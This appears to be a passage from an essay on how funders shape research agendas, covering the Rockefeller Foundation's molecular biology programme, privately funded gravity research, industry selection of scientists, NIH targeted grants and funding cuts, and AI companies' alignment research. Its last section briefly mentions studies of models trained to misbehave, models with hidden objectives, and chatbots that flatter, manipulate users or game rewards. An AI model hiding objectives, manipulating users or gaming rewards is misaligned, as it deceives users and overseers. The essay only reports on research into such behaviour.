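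Which science the foundation funded depended heavily on who ran its natural sciences division. Herman Spoehr, a plant physiologist who took over the division in 1930, wanted to fund the basic science behind agriculture and forestry, but he resigned within a year. The foundation's president, a mathematical physicist, replaced him with Warren Weaver, a former colleague from Wisconsin. Weaver arrived in 1932 convinced that the future of physical science lay in applying it to biology.

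Weaver was a mathematician and had to teach himself enough biology to talk to researchers, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center. He thought physics and chemistry had exact methods that biology lacked, and he asked why "we seem to know so much more about atoms than we do about men." He also had political reasons. During the Depression many people blamed physical science for the slump, and some wanted a moratorium on research. Weaver offered the trustees a science that would help people control themselves as well as machines. In a 1934 report he asked whether genetics could advance far enough "to breed, in the future, superior men."

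Weaver mainly gave project grants, which averaged about $6,700 a year and usually ran for three years. They typically paid for physical scientists and biologists to apply a physical technique to a biological problem. By the end of 1934 he had selected 39 projects, 16 of them in biochemistry and biophysics. Between 1932 and 1959 the division gave more than $90 million for research, a large part of it in biology.

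Weaver chose instruments and people together. He supported The Svedberg of Uppsala, who developed the ultracentrifuge for biochemistry. It spins a solution so fast that large molecules settle out, and their settling speed helps to show their size. In Copenhagen, he funded Niels Bohr, George de Hevesy and August Krogh to use radioactive isotopes, versions of ordinary atoms that a chemist can track through a living body. He also favoured William Astbury of Leeds, who worked out the shapes of large molecules from the way they scatter X-rays. Weaver thought outsiders were doing the most promising work in biochemistry, so few of his biochemical grants went to conventional biochemists. Kohler notes that the older leaders of American biochemistry were "conspicuously absent" from the recipients.

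Weaver compared fields much as an investor would. Nutrition research already had money from governments and drug companies, so he paid only for the biochemistry of vitamins. Biophysics had no departments and few secure jobs, and building it up would have cost too much. He considered experimental embryology healthy but not yet ready for the new instruments, and was content to let it stay small. He concentrated on biochemistry, cell physiology and genetics, where new techniques were almost certain to produce striking results that he could show the trustees.

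Simon Flexner, who led an outside review of the programme in 1934, objected that any such plan would shut out some subjects and tempt scientists into others for the sake of a grant. He also found it odd that mathematicians and physicists should dominate research in biology. Flexner had a rival model to defend, since he ran the Rockefeller Institute, where department heads had complete freedom. But Raymond Fosdick, the trustee who had designed the 1928 reorganisation, admitted the same danger. Once a foundation announces an interest in a subject, he wrote, plenty of institutions "will develop a zeal" for it. He kept the plan but told the officers to use their power carefully.

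### How much credit the foundation deserves

In *The Molecular Vision of Life* (1993), the historian Lily Kay counted 18 Nobel prizes in molecular biology, broadly defined, between 1953 and 1965, and found that 17 went to scientists the Rockefeller Foundation had supported under Weaver. *Rockefeller Foundation establishes molecular biology*, published by the Philanthropy Roundtable, an association of donors, credits the foundation with "almost singlehandedly" rooting the field. The prizes are weaker evidence of the foundation's influence than they look, because a patron that backs able scientists will have backed many future prizewinners even if its money made no difference to their work.

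Weaver himself claimed less for the programme, writing in 1936 that many of his grants had added to the quantity of research without significantly changing its nature. He thought the programme had influenced a few people more deeply, including Astbury, the Copenhagen group and the chemist Linus Pauling at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech).

Kohler agrees that Weaver's scientific ideas weren't new, since reformers in several branches of biology already wanted more physics and chemistry. But Weaver's job, which Kohler calls "manager of science," was new. Weaver surveyed a whole field from inside a foundation, set its priorities and looked for people to carry them out. Kohler thinks this approach changed biochemistry in particular, because it produced a generation of researchers who could use isotopes and ultracentrifuges. Kohler later wrote that Weaver cared mainly about helping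 individuals who worked across disciplines, and that solving particular problems came second.

Kay thought the influence shaped even the idea of life. She argued that molecular biology rose because it suited powerful people who hoped to engineer society, and described its rise as "the selection and promotion of a particular kind of science." Robert Sinsheimer, a biophysicist who had taught at Caltech for twenty years, replied indignantly in Caltech's *Letters* that scientists don't think that way, and that biology went molecular when it did because the tools had become available.

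Weaver's hope of breeding superior men shows that Kay didn't invent the social ambition. But Weaver was trying to persuade anxious trustees, and his words are poor evidence of what Pauling had in mind in the laboratory. Sinsheimer's explanation is also incomplete, because the foundation helped make the tools available by paying for several of the first ultracentrifuges in the United States.

In 1982 the historian Pnina Abir-Am argued that other historians gave the foundation too much credit. According to García Deister's *La centralidad de la Fundación Rockefeller* (2011), she accepted that the money had sped up the use of molecular methods, but denied that it had done much to create molecular biology as a discipline, which came later, after governments had taken over as the main patrons. She called the programme a "colonisation" of biology by physics, in which the foundation paid well-chosen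 scientists with a talent for administration to bring physicists' techniques into biology and make quick progress. The debate that followed included more serious charges, such as the complaint, mentioned in CSPO's *Science Spawned by Foundations*, that the foundation concentrated power unfairly and failed to sustain promising lines of research. Weaver's decision to leave embryology small is the kind of choice the critics had in mind, though nobody knows what embryologists would have found with more money.

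Four historians replied. One of them, John Fuerst, argued that physics had given biology new problems as well as new techniques. Edward Yoxen believed that the foundation organised its grants around problems to change what counted as an explanation in biology. Abir-Am answered that both men had wrongly assumed the foundation's rather old-fashioned philosophy of science governed its grants.

Some of this disagreement is about the meaning of "molecular biology." Weaver introduced the term in 1938 for a broad programme of research with instruments that could reach very small structures. *The Molecular Revolution in Biology* (Olby, 1990) describes how, by the 1950s, the term usually meant the narrower study of how genes made of DNA determine the proteins in a cell. Weaver's programme clearly advanced the broader field, but the narrower one had several sources, including a group that studied viruses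 that infect bacteria, to which James Watson belonged, and a laboratory of Britain's Medical Research Council, where Francis Crick worked. The narrower field is also linked to Weaver through Astbury's laboratory, which took the first X-ray photographs of nucleic acids, the family of molecules that includes DNA.

Abir-Am therefore seems right about the discipline, while her critics seem right about the methods. Biologists would probably have adopted physical techniques without Weaver, but later and with fewer machines.

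The foundation also left molecular biology well funded. By the 1950s government and industry were funding the field on a larger scale, and Weaver planned his own division's shift to funding agriculture. Lilly's dolphin research had no other funders ready to take over when its patrons withdrew.

### Anti-gravity and general relativity

General relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915, explains gravity as a curving of space and time. By 1950 few physicists worked on it, and it had gained little from the postwar boom in physics that Kevles defended. Peter Bergmann, a former assistant of Einstein's, said that to follow the subject you only had to know what your six best friends were doing. John Toll, head of physics at the University of Maryland, attributed the field's small size partly to the difficulty of the work and partly to the federal agencies, which preferred short contracts on subjects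 more immediately useful for defence.

*The price of gravity* (Kaiser and Rickles, 2018) describes the private money that came in instead, and *Behind the scenes of the 1957 Chapel Hill Conference* (Rickles, 2021) abridges that account. The private funding began with Roger Babson, a financier whose sister had drowned when he was a child. He blamed gravity, which he wrote "came up and seized her like a dragon." In 1949 he set up the Gravity Research Foundation and offered prizes for ideas about anti-gravity devices, or about materials that would block, reflect or absorb gravity.

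General relativity rules out such a material. A metal box can keep out an electric field because positive and negative charges in the metal shift until they cancel it. Mass comes in only one kind, so nothing in a sheet of matter can cancel gravity in this way. Most serious physicists stayed away from the competition.

In 1953 Bryce DeWitt, a young physicist who could pursue gravity only as a hobby, won the $1,000 first prize with an essay he wrote in one evening. The essay dismissed the whole idea of a gravity shield, but it said that young physicists would need "external stimuli" to enter the field and hinted that a quantum theory of gravity might open up possibilities that Einstein's theory did not. The hint resembles the oceanographers' habit of painting their projects blue, except that DeWitt had first told his patron that its idea was wrong. The next year's winners were less scrupulous.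 Their paper, which Rickles calls a hoax, attracted military and industrial funders by suggesting that gravity could be converted into nuclear energy.

George Rideout, who ran the competition, passed DeWitt's essay on to wealthy people. One was Agnew Bahnson, who manufactured air-conditioning systems and later wrote a novel about engineers with a gravity-powered flying saucer. Bahnson offered to pay for an institute. DeWitt thought he was another crank until the physicist John Wheeler urged him to reconsider. The Institute of Field Physics was founded in September 1955 at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, led by DeWitt and his wife Cécile, a mathematical physicist.

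Wheeler was afraid that the project would look like a search for perpetual motion. At his suggestion, the institute attached a statement to its publicity denying any connection with "so-called 'anti-gravity research.'" Bahnson accepted this and continued to support the institute, while he kept trying to build an anti-gravity device with a separate collaborator. He sometimes asked DeWitt to assess his experiments, and DeWitt's answers disheartened him.

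The institute's first conference, on the role of gravitation in physics, met at Chapel Hill in 1957. Bahnson paid for little of it directly. Rickles (2011), in *The Chapel Hill Conference in Context*, cites a memorandum in which Bahnson reported that nearly all the money came from outside the institute. He credited Cécile DeWitt, who had written 52 letters to possible donors in two weeks. The Air Force contributed $5,000 and flew in physicists from abroad.

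Physicists at the time disagreed about whether gravitational waves were real or only a product of the mathematics. At Chapel Hill, Richard Feynman described beads that slide along a rod with a little friction. A passing wave would push the beads back and forth, the friction would warm the rod, and the heat could only have come from the wave. Rickles credits the conference with establishing that the waves exist and with prompting the long search that ended when LIGO detected them in 2015. He concludes that without this odd mixture of patrons and physicists, gravity research "would have been set back by decades."

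Bahnson's money more plausibly brought the American revival of gravity research forward by some years than caused it. Rickles (2011) left open whether the armed forces began to fund gravity research because of the institute, a similar one at an aircraft company, or the Cold War and the space race. A relativity conference had already met in Berne in 1955. *Robert Dicke and the naissance of experimental gravity physics, 1957–1967* (2017) attributes the revival of gravity experiments in the late 1950s to better technology and to Dicke, a physicist at Princeton. *The renaissance of General Relativity* (Blum, Lalli and Renn, 2016) describes a gradual return to the mainstream after the war. Bahnson's money also changed DeWitt's job, which in 1955 was to study the physics of explosions at the University of California's Radiation Laboratory.

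### Who chose the projects

Babson also gave colleges grants that they could use only for anti-gravity research. According to Amusing Planet's *Roger Babson* (2018), many of them couldn't work out how to spend the money, which lay untouched for decades. Tufts University eventually used its grant for cosmology. The same mistaken belief in anti-gravity lay behind Babson's essay prize, but DeWitt won it by arguing against that belief, and Stephen Hawking later entered the competition. Rideout persuaded Babson to widen the topic to gravity in general. The foundation dates this change to almost the beginning, while Popular Science's *How One Man Waged War Against Gravity* dates it to 1971. DeWitt won while the announcement still specified gravity shields, so the judges' tolerance mattered as well as the wording.

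A patron's understanding matters most when the patron chooses the projects. Weaver chose them himself, and he knew enough to see openings that the leaders of biochemistry had missed. But any mistake he made about a field affected everyone in it who needed a grant. Bahnson understood far less, which did little harm because he left the physics to the DeWitts and listened to Wheeler.

He was also lucky to be friends with the head of physics at the University of North Carolina, who knew Wheeler. A wealthy enthusiast with different friends might have spent the same money on flying saucers, and historians would have had no reason to write about him. The gravity case shows that a patron with a mistaken motive can help a field, but we can't tell from it how often that happens.

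The availability of other funding also differed. An American university biologist whom Weaver turned down in the 1930s had few other sources of money, although nutrition researchers could apply to government and industry. The foundation lost its dominant position after the war, a change that the subtitle of Abir-Am's *The Rockefeller Foundation and the Post-WW2 Transnational Ecology of Science Policy* (2010) describes as a move from "Solitary Splendor" to a "'Me Too' Agenda." Bahnson was one of very few people willing to fund gravity research in 1955, but within two years the National Science Foundation and the Air Force were contributing as well. The DeWitts could therefore have continued their work if Bahnson had been disappointed and withdrawn his money, though he seems never to have done so.

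Both patrons backed people, but the institute at Chapel Hill left its people much freer to change what they worked on. Peter Higgs was invited there to study gravitation and arrived in 1965, the year after Bahnson died. He worked instead on symmetry breaking in quantum field theory, the subject for which he later won a Nobel Prize.

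## How strong the effect is, in models and in measurements

Weaver and Bahnson influenced their fields mainly by choosing people. A company can bias a field's conclusions the same way, even if every scientist is honest and none changes their mind. Holman and Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, used a case from medicine and a computer model to show how.

One example is a group of drugs for irregular heartbeat. Heart-attack survivors with many extra heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly, and the drugs suppressed the extra beats. Some researchers thought that suppression was good enough evidence that a drug worked, while others wanted to count deaths. Drug companies preferred to fund the researchers who measured heartbeats. In 1989 a large government-funded trial that counted deaths found that patients on two of the drugs died at more than twice the rate of patients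 on a placebo.

### Industrial selection

In Holman and Bruner's model, scientists test whether a new treatment is better than an old one. They use different methods, some of which are more likely than others to favour the new treatment. A company funds the scientists whose methods suit it, which lets them run more experiments, so their results make up more of the shared evidence. Because the field rewards productive scientists, newcomers tend to take up their methods.

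A simpler calculation shows how quickly this can add up. Suppose a field has two approaches and a company funds one of them. Let s be the funded approach's share of the scientists, and let a and b be the factors by which the funded and unfunded groups grow in each round of grants. The funded share after one round is:

s' = s·a / (s·a + (1 − s)·b)

In an invented example, a field of 100 scientists is split equally between the two approaches. The funded group grows by 20 per cent a round (a = 1.2) and the other group stays the same size (b = 1). The funded approach has 54.5 per cent of the scientists after one round, 71 per cent after five, and about 86 per cent after ten. By then the funded group has about 310 members, and the unfunded group still has 50.

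The shares depend only on the ratio of a to b. At the same growth rates, an approach that starts with a tenth of the field would need about twelve rounds to reach half. If the funded group grew by only 5 per cent a round, its share would rise from half of the field to 62 per cent in ten rounds.

Now suppose that every scientist publishes at the same rate, and that studies favour the company's product 90 per cent of the time if they use the funded method and 50 per cent if they use the other. At the start, 70 per cent of all studies favour the product. After ten rounds, 84 per cent do. The product is the same and nobody has altered a result, but anyone who counts studies will think the evidence has become stronger. The same arithmetic describes agenda steering if the two approaches address different questions instead of being different methods for the same question.

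The result depends on several assumptions, and each of them can fail:

- Scientists must differ in method. If they all use the same one, the company has nobody to select.
- Money must lead to growth. If universities hired without regard to grants or publications, the funded group would gain much less.
- No other funder makes up the difference. A second patron that backed the neglected approach could raise b until it equalled a.
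- No decisive test intervenes. The heart-drug trial measured what doctors cared about, so its result counted for more than any number of studies of heartbeats.
- The advantage must last. If grants stop producing new jobs after three rounds, the funded approach stops at 63 per cent.

The company doesn't have to know in advance which scientists will produce results it likes. In later simulations, it learns this by funding scientists and seeing what they find, and it can still shift the field's consensus. Holman and Bruner also warn that independent funding can make the problem worse without further restrictions, because a funder that rewards productive scientists may reward the ones the company has already made productive.

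Neither the model nor the arithmetic shows how large the effect is in a real field. The growth factors could be 1.2 and 1, or nearly equal. But the model does show that most debates about industry funding can miss a bias in the field as a whole, because they ask whether individual scientists kept their integrity. Wade and colleagues' count of underwater noise studies is consistent with this, since much of the difference came from which institutions did the research.

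### Tobacco, sugar and the research agenda

The tobacco industry used selection on a large scale. In 1954 American cigarette companies set up a research committee, later called the Council for Tobacco Research, which gave grants to university scientists for over forty years. Much of the money went to respectable work on other possible causes of disease, such as genes, viruses and stress. The findings could be sound and still help the companies, which told the public that cancer had many possible causes and that scientists needed to do more research. Bravo and Elliott, in *Industry-Funded Science and Its Consequences for Reproducibility*, list both this kind of "distraction" and industrial selection as effects on a whole scientific community.

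Tobacco money also produced plain conclusion bias. *The Tobacco Industry's Role in the 16 Cities Study* questioned whether the data in an industry-funded study of secondhand smoke exposure supported the study's conclusions. It also pointed out that outsiders can examine the industry's methods only because millions of pages of its internal documents are public. Few other industries have had to open their files this way, so the fame of the tobacco case is poor evidence that it was unusual.

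The sugar industry's payments are harder to interpret. Cristin Kearns, Laura Schmidt and Stanton Glantz reported in 2016 that an American trade group had paid Harvard nutrition researchers $6,500 in the 1960s (roughly $50,000 in 2016 dollars) for a review of diet and heart disease. The review played down the evidence against sugar and blamed fat and cholesterol. The trade group set the review's objective, supplied some of the articles and saw drafts, but the published version did not mention its role. The historians David Merritt Johns and Gerald Oppenheimer replied in 2018 that scientists were not expected to disclose such funding at the time, and that the Harvard researchers already believed fat was the main problem. If they are right, the trade group selected scientists who agreed with it, as funders do in the model. Even if the researchers did not sell their opinions, that would not make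 the review a fair sample of what scientists thought.

The sugar industry's influence on dental research is a clearer case of agenda steering. In a 2015 article, Kearns, Glantz and Schmidt described how the sugar trade favoured research on enzymes that would break up dental plaque and on a vaccine against tooth decay, either of which might have protected teeth without anyone eating less sugar. The industry also helped set the agenda for government-funded research. In 1971 the US government's dental research institute started a national programme on tooth decay, and its first call for proposals incorporated 78 per cent of what the sugar trade group had submitted.

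Food companies still fund research that directs attention away from their products. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes a study of projects sponsored by the food industry. Of these projects, 40 per cent looked at lack of physical activity as a cause of poor health and 10 per cent at highly processed food. Lack of exercise is a real health risk, so each of the projects on physical activity may have been worth doing. The same article cites a 2006 overview of drug trials, which found that most company-funded trials compared a drug with a placebo, with another product of the same company, or with a different dose of the same drug. Doctors can't learn from such trials whether a rival's drug works better.

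Alice Fabbri and colleagues collected the wider evidence in a scoping review, which maps what researchers have studied without combining the results into a single estimate. They searched three large databases for studies of corporate influence on research agendas in any field, published up to September 2017, and found only 36. According to the University of Sydney (2018), where they worked, 19 of these showed that industry tends to favour research on products, processes or activities that companies can sell. Another seven used internal company documents to trace how industries promoted topics that supported their legal and political positions, and the remaining ten asked researchers about their experiences.

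The 19 studies mostly compared the topics of company-funded research with those of other research at one point in time. This shows that companies pay for different questions. It doesn't show that scientists would otherwise have studied something else, because a company may just be paying people who were already interested in its products. It also doesn't show that the neglected questions went unanswered, since governments may have funded them. The document studies give better evidence of intention, but mainly for industries that lawyers and journalists had reason to investigate. The review supports a pattern across several industries but gives no figure for how far any field moved.

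Interviews and surveys can't fill this gap. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on* reports mixed findings on whether industry links skew university scientists' agendas, and notes that scientists who answer such surveys may not notice outside influences on their choices. Oreskes raised the same problem about the memories of Navy-funded oceanographers. At a National Academies workshop, published as *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023), Lisa Bero, one of Fabbri's co-authors, described interviews and internal documents as ways to find out how bias arises. To measure the size of the bias, researchers need a change in funding that the scientists being studied didn't cause.

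### The price of a change of subject

Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, measured how much money it takes to move scientists to new topics. He studied the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds research in two main ways. In the open competition, scientists can propose almost anything related to health. The NIH also issues requests for applications, which set money aside for a stated subject, such as new technologies for studying the microbes that live in the human body.

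Such requests come partly from Congress and partly from NIH staff who want to fill gaps. After the Zika outbreak, Congress asked for research on the virus, and the NIH included a vaccine in a broader request covering many dangerous microbes. Myers found that staff often chose subjects in which they had no active grants. This helps in measuring steering, because a request for work that scientists are already doing wouldn't show whether a funder can change what they study.

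To measure how far each request was from a scientist's past work, Myers used software to compare the wording of the request's aims with that of the scientist's earlier papers. The software gives two documents a high score when they share rare terms. He then estimated how a scientist's chance of applying depended on this similarity, the money available, and the number of rivals the scientist could expect. Leaving out the rivals would have made scientists look much less interested in money than they are, because larger sums attract more rivals.

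Similarity mattered far more to scientists than money. It took a fourfold increase in expected funding to offset a one-standard-deviation change of direction, which is a fairly small move. An earlier version of the abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put the increase at $1 million a year. Myers's lecture slides, *The Economics of Science* (2024), give an elasticity of about 0.1, so 10 per cent more expected funding shifts a scientist's direction by roughly 1 per cent.

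Myers illustrates the size of the move with a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. Testing a dengue vaccine in the same species would be a close follow-up. Testing a DNA vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV would be about one standard deviation further away, and most outsiders would struggle to tell the two projects apart. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) adds that scientists whose past work was in the top one per cent for similarity to a request were especially likely to apply. The effect of being that close was roughly a hundred times that of being at the 80th percentile.

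Changing subjects is hard partly because a single piece of laboratory equipment often costs more than $100,000. Scientists also know more about their own subject than about others, and many like it better. Switching is probably easier in fields where people mainly need a computer, so the fourfold figure shouldn't be applied to them. The estimate also comes from requests for research on subjects that NIH staff thought scientists had neglected, and scientists may have had good reasons for neglecting them.

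Targeted funding can work despite its high costs. Applicants to the requests were more likely to win funding than applicants in the open competition, and their awards were larger. The winners' research changed direction and did not change back. Myers found that targeted research attracts more productive scientists, which may more than offset its extra cost. But he warns that these results apply to requests at the scale the NIH used at the time. A funder that wanted to move half a field would soon run out of people who were already close to the subject.

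A funder with a fixed budget therefore does best to look for scientists who already work near its subject, as Weaver did in biochemistry. If most established scientists take the money and continue their existing research, that would also explain why Weaver thought many of his grants had changed so little.

Even when a funder gets its subject studied, it doesn't control where the results are used. In the same slides, Myers reports that Azoulay, Li, Graff Zivin and Sampat found that half of the patents generated by additional NIH money were for diseases other than the one the money was meant for.

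### When federal money falls

In 2004 DARPA cut its budget for university computer science from $214 million to $123 million. One of the government's reasons was that companies were paying for more university research. *Cutting the Innovation Engine* (Babina, He and colleagues, 2023) studied what happens to researchers after cuts like this, when they may turn to private money.

Babina and colleagues had records of every person paid from a research grant at 22 American universities between 2001 and 2017, and linked these to tax records, patents and biomedical publications. They looked for narrow federal programmes whose funding fell by at least 40 per cent in a year and later recovered. They excluded programmes whose funding had changed greatly in the two years before the cut, since scientists might have anticipated it. This left 61 programmes with a cut and 210 without one. About 1,300 researchers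 had received most of their money from a programme that was cut, and the study compared changes in their work with changes in the work of 16,700 others.

| Outcome | Average in the sample | Effect of a cut |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of founding a high-tech startup in a year | 0.23% | down by about 80% |
| Chance of being an inventor on a patent in a year | 0.23% | roughly doubled |
| Biomedical publications per year | 0.30 | down by about 15% |
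| Chance of working at a university in a year | 50% | down by about 30%, to roughly 35% |
| Private funding, in fields that had some | – | up by 29% |

Total funding fell by 14 per cent, less than federal funding did, because private money replaced part of the loss. The missing publications tended to be basic research, in better journals and with more citations. The extra patents tended to have few citations. Private firms also owned more of the patents. Over 40 per cent of firm-owned patents belonged to a firm that was also paying for the research, compared with 1.6 per cent if firms and patents had been matched at random.

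Babina and colleagues think contracts explain much of this. A federal grant usually leaves researchers free to publish a discovery or start a company based on it, while a corporate sponsor often claims rights to the results. If researchers had simply become less productive with less money, patents should have fallen too. A shift from basic to applied research, by itself, should not have reduced startups so steeply.

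The main doubt about such a design is that the government may have cut programmes in fields that were already declining. But the cuts were temporary, and Babina and colleagues found no matching change in startups or patents across the related industries and technologies. The effects were also concentrated among researchers whose grants were at least two years old, who were more likely to need new money that year. Sudden funding increases had the opposite effects on publications and patents, although there were only 27 such increases and the estimates were noisy.

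I think the evidence that federal cuts changed what researchers produced is stronger than the evidence that the switch to private funders caused the change. Private money's share of researchers' funding rose by only about three percentage points, while patents rose by about 0.004 per researcher per year. If the switch explained the whole rise, a researcher who moved entirely from federal to private money would gain about 0.13 patents a year, roughly sixteen times the average for faculty in the sample. A few researchers may have moved to sponsors that patent heavily, but other causes probably contributed. "Private" funding also includes money from non-profit organisations, whose contracts may be quite different from those of companies.

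The data also come only from leading research universities, and the publication records cover only biomedicine. The overall fall in publications is no longer statistically significant under other reasonable assumptions about how researchers' outcomes are correlated, but the fall in basic and highly cited papers still is. Patents, startups and papers show what form the results took and who owned them, but they provide little evidence of whether a researcher was still asking the same question.

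A longer and larger withdrawal happened in the 1970s. *Retreating from Science* (Gross, Sampat and Zhang, 2026) studies the Defense Department's retreat from university research, which it had supported heavily since 1945. Under political pressure, its funding fell by nearly two-thirds by the mid-1970s and never fully recovered. Universities then had fewer scientists, trained fewer PhDs and produced less research. Early-career scientists who had defence money in 1970 were more likely than their peers to leave universities, and many went to industry. Some patented more, but science-based innovation declined in the related technologies.

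The size of this fall doesn't contradict the milder accounts of the Mansfield Amendment by Briscoe at ONR and the National Research Council on the main AI laboratories, because particular offices and favoured centres can keep their money while the total drops. The results also bear on the dispute between Forman and Kevles. If military money had mainly been keeping scientists away from other work, that work should have grown when that funding fell. Much of the research shrank instead, and the United States lost some of its lead in the fields the military had driven. But because no patron fully replaced the military, the results don't show what a civilian patron would have funded.

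The Defense Department was also worse off, as fewer new PhDs went to work in the defence industry. In the most affected technologies, defence patents that drew on science rose at first but fell in the long run, which fits the idea that companies were using up a stock of people and knowledge that nobody was replacing.

### Who enters and who stays

Myers found that established scientists hardly change their research direction for money, while Babina and colleagues found large changes after researchers lost funding. The two results are consistent if funders influence a field mainly by affecting who can enter it, stay in it and hire others. In Babina and colleagues' data, the fall in startups was clearest among graduate students and postdocs. Gross and colleagues likewise found that the departures from universities were among early-career scientists. A professor whose grant ends usually keeps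 their job and speciality, but the people paid from the grant may lose both.

Studies of delayed grants show this more directly, because the money usually arrives in the end. Tham (2020), in *Science, Interrupted*, found that laboratories waiting for an NIH grant renewal cut their monthly spending by more than 20 per cent on average over about two years, and by over 90 per cent at the lowest point. Most of the cut was in payments to employees, and laboratories with other grants cut less. Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024) followed the employees and found that, in laboratories with a single main grant, a funding gap of more than 30 days raised the chance that an employee would no longer be working in the United States by three percentage points, or about 40 per cent. An administrative delay can therefore affect a trainee's career even when the professor's research plan doesn't change.

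Grant design seems to work in a similar way. *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (Myers and Tham, 2023) asked academic researchers how hypothetical grants of random size and length would affect their work. Tenured professors said they would take more risks with longer grants, but other researchers did not. Researchers also said they would be less concerned with speed if grants were either longer or larger. These effects were small, and Myers and Tham concluded that the terms of a grant matter more for who applies than for what the winners do. People's answers about hypothetical grants may not match their behaviour, but here they agree with what scientists did when the NIH offered real money.

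Recent cuts may produce better evidence. In March 2025, after disruptions to federal funding, Azoulay, Sadun and Scur surveyed 916 PhD students and postdocs in American biomedical laboratories. According to Agarwal's *Study Shows Early-Career Scientists in the U.S. Are Rethinking Their Future*, many were reconsidering whether to pursue an academic career or stay in the country. The survey recorded intentions in a frightening year, and it will take time to learn how many left academia or the country.

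Funders can still influence established scientists, though. Faculty accounted for the whole fall in publications in Babina and colleagues' study, and scientists who won the targeted grants Myers studied changed direction. DARPA's speech researchers adopted new methods quickly once their scores depended on it. A funder can probably change a scientist's methods, or what happens to the results, for less money than it would take to change their subject. Nobody has measured all three in the same field, so this is a guess.

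Funders have more influence in a young field because newcomers make up more of it. To use invented numbers again, suppose an old field of 1,000 researchers gains 30 a year and a young one of 100 gains 50. A single funder chooses what all the newcomers work on, and nobody leaves or changes subject. After five years, the funder has chosen the work of 13 per cent of the old field's researchers and 71 per cent of the young one's, without having to persuade any established researcher.

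The costs of changing subject, which Myers measured, also give an old field some protection. In a model by the economist Daron Acemoglu, which Myers discusses in his slides, scientists work too little on technologies that nobody can sell yet, because someone else may overtake their discovery before it pays. Scientists who find it hard to leave an unfashionable subject partly correct this, because they are still working on it if it becomes valuable. A young field has few such people. Its researchers can also change subject more easily, so a funder can move them more easily, but a second funder can move them back. Moving them back becomes harder once they have built laboratories, trained students and come to prefer the subjects they were first paid to study.

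## Alignment research paid for by AI companies

AT&T paid for research on hearing that improved its telephone lines, kept its best method to itself, and did little work on musical tones or sign language. If AI companies behave the same way, they will probably pay more for alignment research that improves a model or helps to clear it for release, and less for research that is slow, mainly helps the public, or makes the company look bad.

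AI companies have a commercial reason to study some alignment topics. Models that confidently state falsehoods annoy customers, and tests for dangerous abilities help a company decide whether a model is ready for sale. Companies have less reason to fund alignment theory, which may take decades and produce nothing to sell, or research on whether people become too attached to chatbots, which could end up as evidence in a lawsuit.

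A lot of alignment research serves both the company and the public. A model that ignores instructions or hides its mistakes is both unsafe and hard to sell, so a large number of company papers on alignment could reflect either commercial motives or concern for safety. Better evidence of motive comes from cases where the company's interests differ from the public's, such as research on harm done by products already on the market, projects that will not pay off for years, and findings that cost the company money.

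### What companies publish

In 2024 Delaney, Guest and Williams of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, published *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*. They sorted 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024 into nine approaches to safety. Because companies don't publish all their research, they also considered what a company would gain from each approach. They named three areas that had few or no papers and that companies seemed unlikely to take up. These were safety among many interacting AI systems, new designs for AI that would be safe from the start, and "model organisms," which are models that researchers train to misbehave so they can study the result.

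The forecast has been inaccurate for the first two areas. In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, a study of a model organism. In 2026 Google DeepMind joined several other funders in offering up to $10 million for research on interacting AI systems. The third area is the furthest from companies' products.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examines 9,439 papers from January 2020 to March 2025 on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. The researchers used a language model to help identify 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, and credited each institution in proportion to its share of a paper's authors. On that count, 16 per cent of the companies'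 papers concerned safety or reliability, compared with 12 per cent of the universities'.

The companies' safety papers concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release. Strauss and colleagues found that only university researchers still gave much attention to bias, meaning unjustified differences in how a model treats people of different races, sexes or incomes. They also searched titles and abstracts for words linked to risky uses and known harms of AI, and found them in about 4 per cent of company papers and 6 per cent of university papers. They conclude that companies "severely neglect" the risks of products in use.

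A gap between 4 and 6 per cent is small, and most of it comes from a few topics. Dividing their counts by each group's total output (1,527 company papers and 3,578 university papers) gives these rates:

| Topic | Company papers per 1,000 | University papers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 6 | 15 |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 5 | 15 |
| Finance | 6 | 10 |
| False statements and coding errors | 16 | 8 |
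| Audits, disclosure and standards | 5 | 4 |
| Flattery, persuasion, addiction and gaming of rewards | 4 | 4 |
| Advertising and hiring | 3 | 4 |
| Copyright | 1 | 1 |

For their size, the companies published twice as much as the universities on false statements and coding errors. This is expected from the telephone comparison, since those faults spoil the product. The low figure for misinformation fits too. Medicine and finance are weaker evidence, because a university is much more likely than an AI company to have a hospital or a business school. Both groups neglected the other awkward topics about equally, including copyright and the ways a chatbot might manipulate its users. No paper on behaviour from either group dealt with addiction or with people forming relationships with chatbots.

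These rates rest on short lists of search words and very few papers, with only six from companies on flattery and persuasion. Strauss and colleagues also left out system cards, the long documents in which companies report tests of a new model, and those contain a good deal about how products behave. Companies surely know more about their products than they publish, since they hold the records of users' conversations and safety incidents. A shortage of papers may therefore reflect secrecy more than a lack of interest. The public learns equally little either way, but the remedy depends on whether companies need a reason to do the research or a reason to release it.

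Strauss and colleagues attribute the pattern to commercial motives and to what they call "x-risk" ideology, a concern with unlikely but catastrophic outcomes, up to human extinction. They think this ideology spread from a small group of thinkers to the companies and then to universities. If they are right, part of what looks like company steering came from the researchers' own beliefs, much as some oceanographers shared the Navy's anti-communism. Strauss and colleagues work for a project that campaigns for disclosure by AI companies, and their main recommendation is more disclosure. Their counts don't depend on that position, but it may have influenced their use of the word "severely".

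Anthropic's research has since spread beyond testing models before release. At the start of December 2026, its *Research* page listed 50 posts by its alignment team, 39 by the team that probes models for dangerous abilities, 35 by its interpretability team, 30 by the team that studies effects on society and 28 by its economics team. The last two teams account for a quarter of the 232 posts on the page. This count treats major studies and short notices alike, and a study of how AI affects jobs may be less awkward for the company than a study of how its chatbot affects lonely people. Still, a company with no interest in its products' effects would hardly keep two teams to study them.

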